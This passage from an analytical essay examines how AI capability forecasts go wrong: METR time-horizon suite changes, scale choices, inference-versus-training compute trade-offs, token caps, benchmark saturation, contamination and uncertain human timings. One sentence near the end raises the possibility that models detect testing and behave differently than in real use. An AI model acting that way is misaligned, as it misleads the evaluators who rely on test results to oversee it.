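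Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme. This probably overstates METR's share, since 52 is exactly two horizons (at 50% and 80% success) for each of the 26 models. Counting each model once would give METR 26 of 45 results, or 58%.

Even with a 58% share, one organisation's mistake affects most of the data at once. METR (2026) reported in March that it had recently fixed a modelling mistake. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so everyone who had used the old figures had slightly overestimated the trend. A second programme with its own tasks and human timings would help expose such errors.

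Costa worked alone and chose the models for this analysis, so the percentages describe only that sample. The overlap may be better for cyber tasks, because the Lyptus study also estimated time horizons for open-weight models.

### When the test changes

Testers replace tasks as models outgrow them, and a trend that runs across the replacement mixes two scales. To link the scales, researchers test some models on both versions and fit a line:

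log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon).

One doubling of the horizon on the old version becomes β doublings on the new one, so the new doubling time is the old one divided by β. If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. If β is above 1, it widens the differences between models and shortens the doubling time.

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved from its original suite of 170 tasks to Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Several models have a 50% horizon on both suites:

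| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The old model's result fell and the newer models' results rose. From seven models with results on both suites, Costa estimates a β of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). Dividing a doubling time of 165 days by this β gives 137 days, with a range of 119 to 162. METR's own estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two sets of models differ slightly.

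The change of suite moves forecast dates by months. A forecaster starting from Claude Opus 4.5 would have expected a horizon of 167 hours, about one working month, after 28 months with the original suite and after 21 months with the new one.

In the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled every 6.2 months on METR's original suite and every 4.9 months on its new one. Combining GPT-4's old result with GPT-5's new one, without linking the two suites, gives 5.5 months, which does not describe progress on either suite. METR considers the new suite better overall but thinks its tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two doubling times measure slightly different things.

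Seven models are too few to estimate the slope β well. Costa calculates that a link of this quality has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. To detect a 10% difference with the same probability, testers would need about 31 models tested on both of METR's suites. For MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, they would need about 23.

So many models are needed because the uncertainty in a slope shrinks only with the square root of their number. Detecting a departure two and a half times smaller takes about four times as many models. The square-root rule alone would give about six times, but a very small sample also gives a poor estimate of the noise, and that estimate improves as models are added. Both figures assume that the noise and the spread of scores stay the same. A 10% departure matters because over two years it would lengthen the horizon predicted from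 a 165-day doubling time by about 36%.

Testers can reduce the number by choosing models from across the range of old scores. But METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Open-weight models would make good permanent reference points, since nobody can withdraw them.

METR has since changed its tests again (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Anyone who wants to continue the 1.1 series will need another link between the old tests and the new ones.

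### Scales without equal units

The result of a link also depends on how researchers express the scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, the slope was 1.31, which suggests that MMLU-Pro stretches differences between models by about a third. The slope was 0.98 after a logit transformation, which converts a score p to ln(p / (1 − p)) and spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. The same scores therefore support opposite conclusions about whether switching to MMLU-Pro changes the apparent pace of progress. The two tests also differ in their questions and answer options, so no transformation makes them equivalent.

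The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability is known to have equal units. A temperature scale has equal units, so a rise from 20 to 30 degrees is as large as one from 30 to 40. Nobody has shown that a ten-point rise on Epoch AI's index is the same improvement everywhere on the scale, because the size of the units depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes. If equal steps in time horizon were equal steps in capability, the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress combined, since the measured horizon more than doubled.

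The essay also questions whether the index and the time horizon independently confirm that progress sped up in 2024. Designers choose tasks that distinguish between the models available at the time, and a change in how they choose them could make progress appear to speed up on both measures.

This is a good reason to distrust claims about how large a leap was. It matters less for a forecast that a model will achieve a particular result on a fixed test, since whether a model completes AISI's Zero Energy range does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. But the extrapolation behind such a forecast does, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. Straight-line fits on two scales therefore give different predictions, which move further apart the longer the forecast runs. A forecaster can fit the trend on two plausible scales and include both predictions in the forecast's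 uncertainty range.

### Running longer instead of training more

A user can make up for a smaller training run by letting the model write out more reasoning, produce many answers or search through possible solutions. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, drew on several such techniques to estimate how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute.

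| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute it can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very concrete skills | 10 to 100 times | about tenfold |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100-fold |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check and many cheap attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000- to 10,000-fold |

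They had seen the largest exchanges only in programming problems and formal mathematics. Writing exploits might also qualify, but most laboratory work would not, because it is harder to check. Combining techniques usually brings less than the sum of their separate gains because they overlap.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the general rate in the reverse direction, stating that ten times the inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. Ord took this rate from Villalobos and Atkinson, so it is not independent support.

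*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checked the rate against newer models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but these token counts differ by a factor of about 14. The difference in inference compute is probably even smaller, because models from smaller training runs tend to have fewer parameters and so use less compute per token. The models also came from different developers, so part of the gap may come from differences in their methods.

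Using more tokens can make up for less training compute only up to a point. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, performance levelled off in every period, and models with more training compute did better at any given token budget. The rate of substitution also varies between tasks. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token, but on another test the smaller model gained more.

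By a rough calculation, replacing training compute with inference compute most benefits those with few tasks to run. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2.5 million tokens per task, which takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Using thirty times as many tokens would take 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP. If those extra tokens make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP perform as well as one trained with 10^26, they save 9 × 10^25 FLOP of training, and total compute stays lower until the model has done about six million tasks. A company with millions of customers would therefore rather train more, but an intruder with a dozen valuable targets would do better to run an existing model for longer.

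A forecast based only on training compute can underestimate how soon an intruder could gain a capability by using more inference compute. If the extra inference replaces a tenfold increase in training compute, and training compute grows fourfold a year, the intruder could gain the capability about 20 months before the forecast date. The error is smaller if the tests behind the forecast already let the models run for a long time.

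#### What a token cap hides

Giving every model the same token cap keeps scores comparable, as in AISI's cyber series, but cuts off models that would have scored higher with more tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the token limits of six models on five benchmarks to measure how much such caps lower scores.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
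|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Still, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later models generally kept improving beyond them. Across the benchmarks, newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, and only sometimes because they used fewer tokens.

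A fixed token cap can therefore understate progress as well as capability. Suppose an older model scores 40% with one million tokens and 42% with ten million, while a newer one scores 50% and 65%. The newer model is ahead by 10 points at the smaller budget and 23 at the larger. AISI's cyber trend also became steeper when AISI raised the cap.

Test scores also depend on more than the token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more answers raised scores by 25 points when they were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they were not. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish performance curves over a wide range of budgets and compare generations of models at the same budgets.

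Forecasts based on training compute can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to token budgets. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports on METR's study of the company's internal research. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up to match, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI in the research. A forecaster who assumed a fixed relation between training compute and score would have predicted only about half of the gain.

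### Saturated tests and leaked answers

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that seems attainable. They found saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, more often in older ones. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap:

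saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference. An index near 1 means the test no longer separates the leaders.

The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice about how to calculate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. On a test with 10,000 questions and scores of 90% and 88%, this gives an index of 0.82, which they class as high saturation. With the full number of questions, the index is practically zero. When they used the full number across their data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% kept the same class. The finding that older tests are more saturated is therefore more reliable than the count.

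When a benchmark saturates, forecasts based on percentage scores predict dates that are too late. Time-horizon estimates can keep rising, but they become very uncertain. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that Time Horizon 1.1 was already nearly saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that interval covers about 16 months of progress. The remedy is to add harder tasks before the leading models complete the existing ones.

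Contamination, in which a model has seen test material during training, makes scores too high and forecast dates too early. It probably affects recent models most, because they have had more opportunity to train on any given test. Memorised code contributed to most of GLM-5.3's successes in Irregular's test even though the planted flaws were new, so planting new flaws in existing code may not be enough to prevent contamination. Testers would do better to write the programs themselves and keep them private.

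Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with public data did not saturate faster than private ones. This is weak evidence that contamination is harmless, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private.

### Tools and human timings

Weak elicitation, meaning poor prompts, tools or token budgets, makes scores too low and forecasts too late. METR measured the effect of tools when it moved its tests to new software. On the original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new, and GPT-4o had horizons of 9.2 and 6.0 minutes. For o3, the difference equals about five weeks of progress at a 131-day doubling time. That difference nearly disappeared on the new task suite, where o3 had horizons of 116 and 119 minutes, so some of it may have been chance. Testers can limit this error by trying several set-ups, reporting the best result for each model,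 and putting equal effort into old and new models.

The human completion times used to calculate a time horizon are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and used estimates for the rest. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, answers part of this objection. It included the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed much more. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and accounting for failures raised horizons by 28–47%, equivalent to about 7 to 10 weeks of progress. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons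 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress.

Witkin's criticism therefore applies more to the length of the horizon than to its growth. One possible bias in the growth rate remains untested. If METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, those people would have finished faster than typical experts. Long tasks would then look shorter, and growth slower, than they really are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. More timings of long tasks by people of known and similar skill would reduce the errors in both the horizon's length and its growth rate.

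Better timings would not make the tasks more realistic. Witkin notes that computers can score all of METR's original tasks, which excludes much work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A horizon measured on automatically scored tasks is therefore likely to overstate a model's ability to do open-ended research, including much of biology, more than its ability to write exploits.

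Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently than in real use, which could make any of these measurements misleading.

### A forecast that someone can check

Costa proposes that every dated forecast state its target, the test version, the testing conditions, the data behind the trend and a plan for checking the result. The table applies this proposal to a forecast that someone might have made in early 2026 by extending AISI's cyber trend.

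| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Longest time horizon of any released model on cyber tasks |
| Test version | AISI's narrow suite, as it stood in February 2026 |
| Token budget | 2.5 million per task |
| Success rate | 80% |
| Data used | Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, and a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Prediction and range | 60 minutes; 56 to 73 minutes when leaving out one model at a time |
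| Date | June 2026 |

AISI later estimated the horizon of the best models in mid-2026 at roughly 2 hours with this budget and 14 hours with 50 million tokens. Because the example states its budget, readers can see that the prediction was too low by a factor of about two. Without the budget, they could compare the prediction with the 14-hour figure and conclude that it was too low by a factor of 14.

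The result also fell far outside the range, which accounted only for the choice of models. Costa warns against treating such a narrow range as if it also covered changes in the test, the conditions and the sources. Forecasters can find out how wide their ranges should be by fixing the method in advance, applying it to past data and counting how often the ranges contain the results. About nine in ten 90% ranges should contain the result.

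An official who has to make a decision this year might object that few forecasts could meet such a standard, which would leave policymakers with none. Costa replies that forecasters can use imperfect measurements as long as they show where the extrapolation begins. A trend by release date can be useful even when nobody knows the models' training compute, and an expert survey can help even if the respondents had different criteria in mind.

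The reply is convincing for most of the items in the table, since a forecaster already knows them and can state them in a few lines. Linking test versions and testing more models are expensive, but a forecaster without those results can still publish a wider range. The objection is stronger when the range is wide enough to support either acting now or waiting two years. The official then has to weigh the consequences of preparing too early against those of preparing too late, and a single precise date would make that decision look easier than it is.
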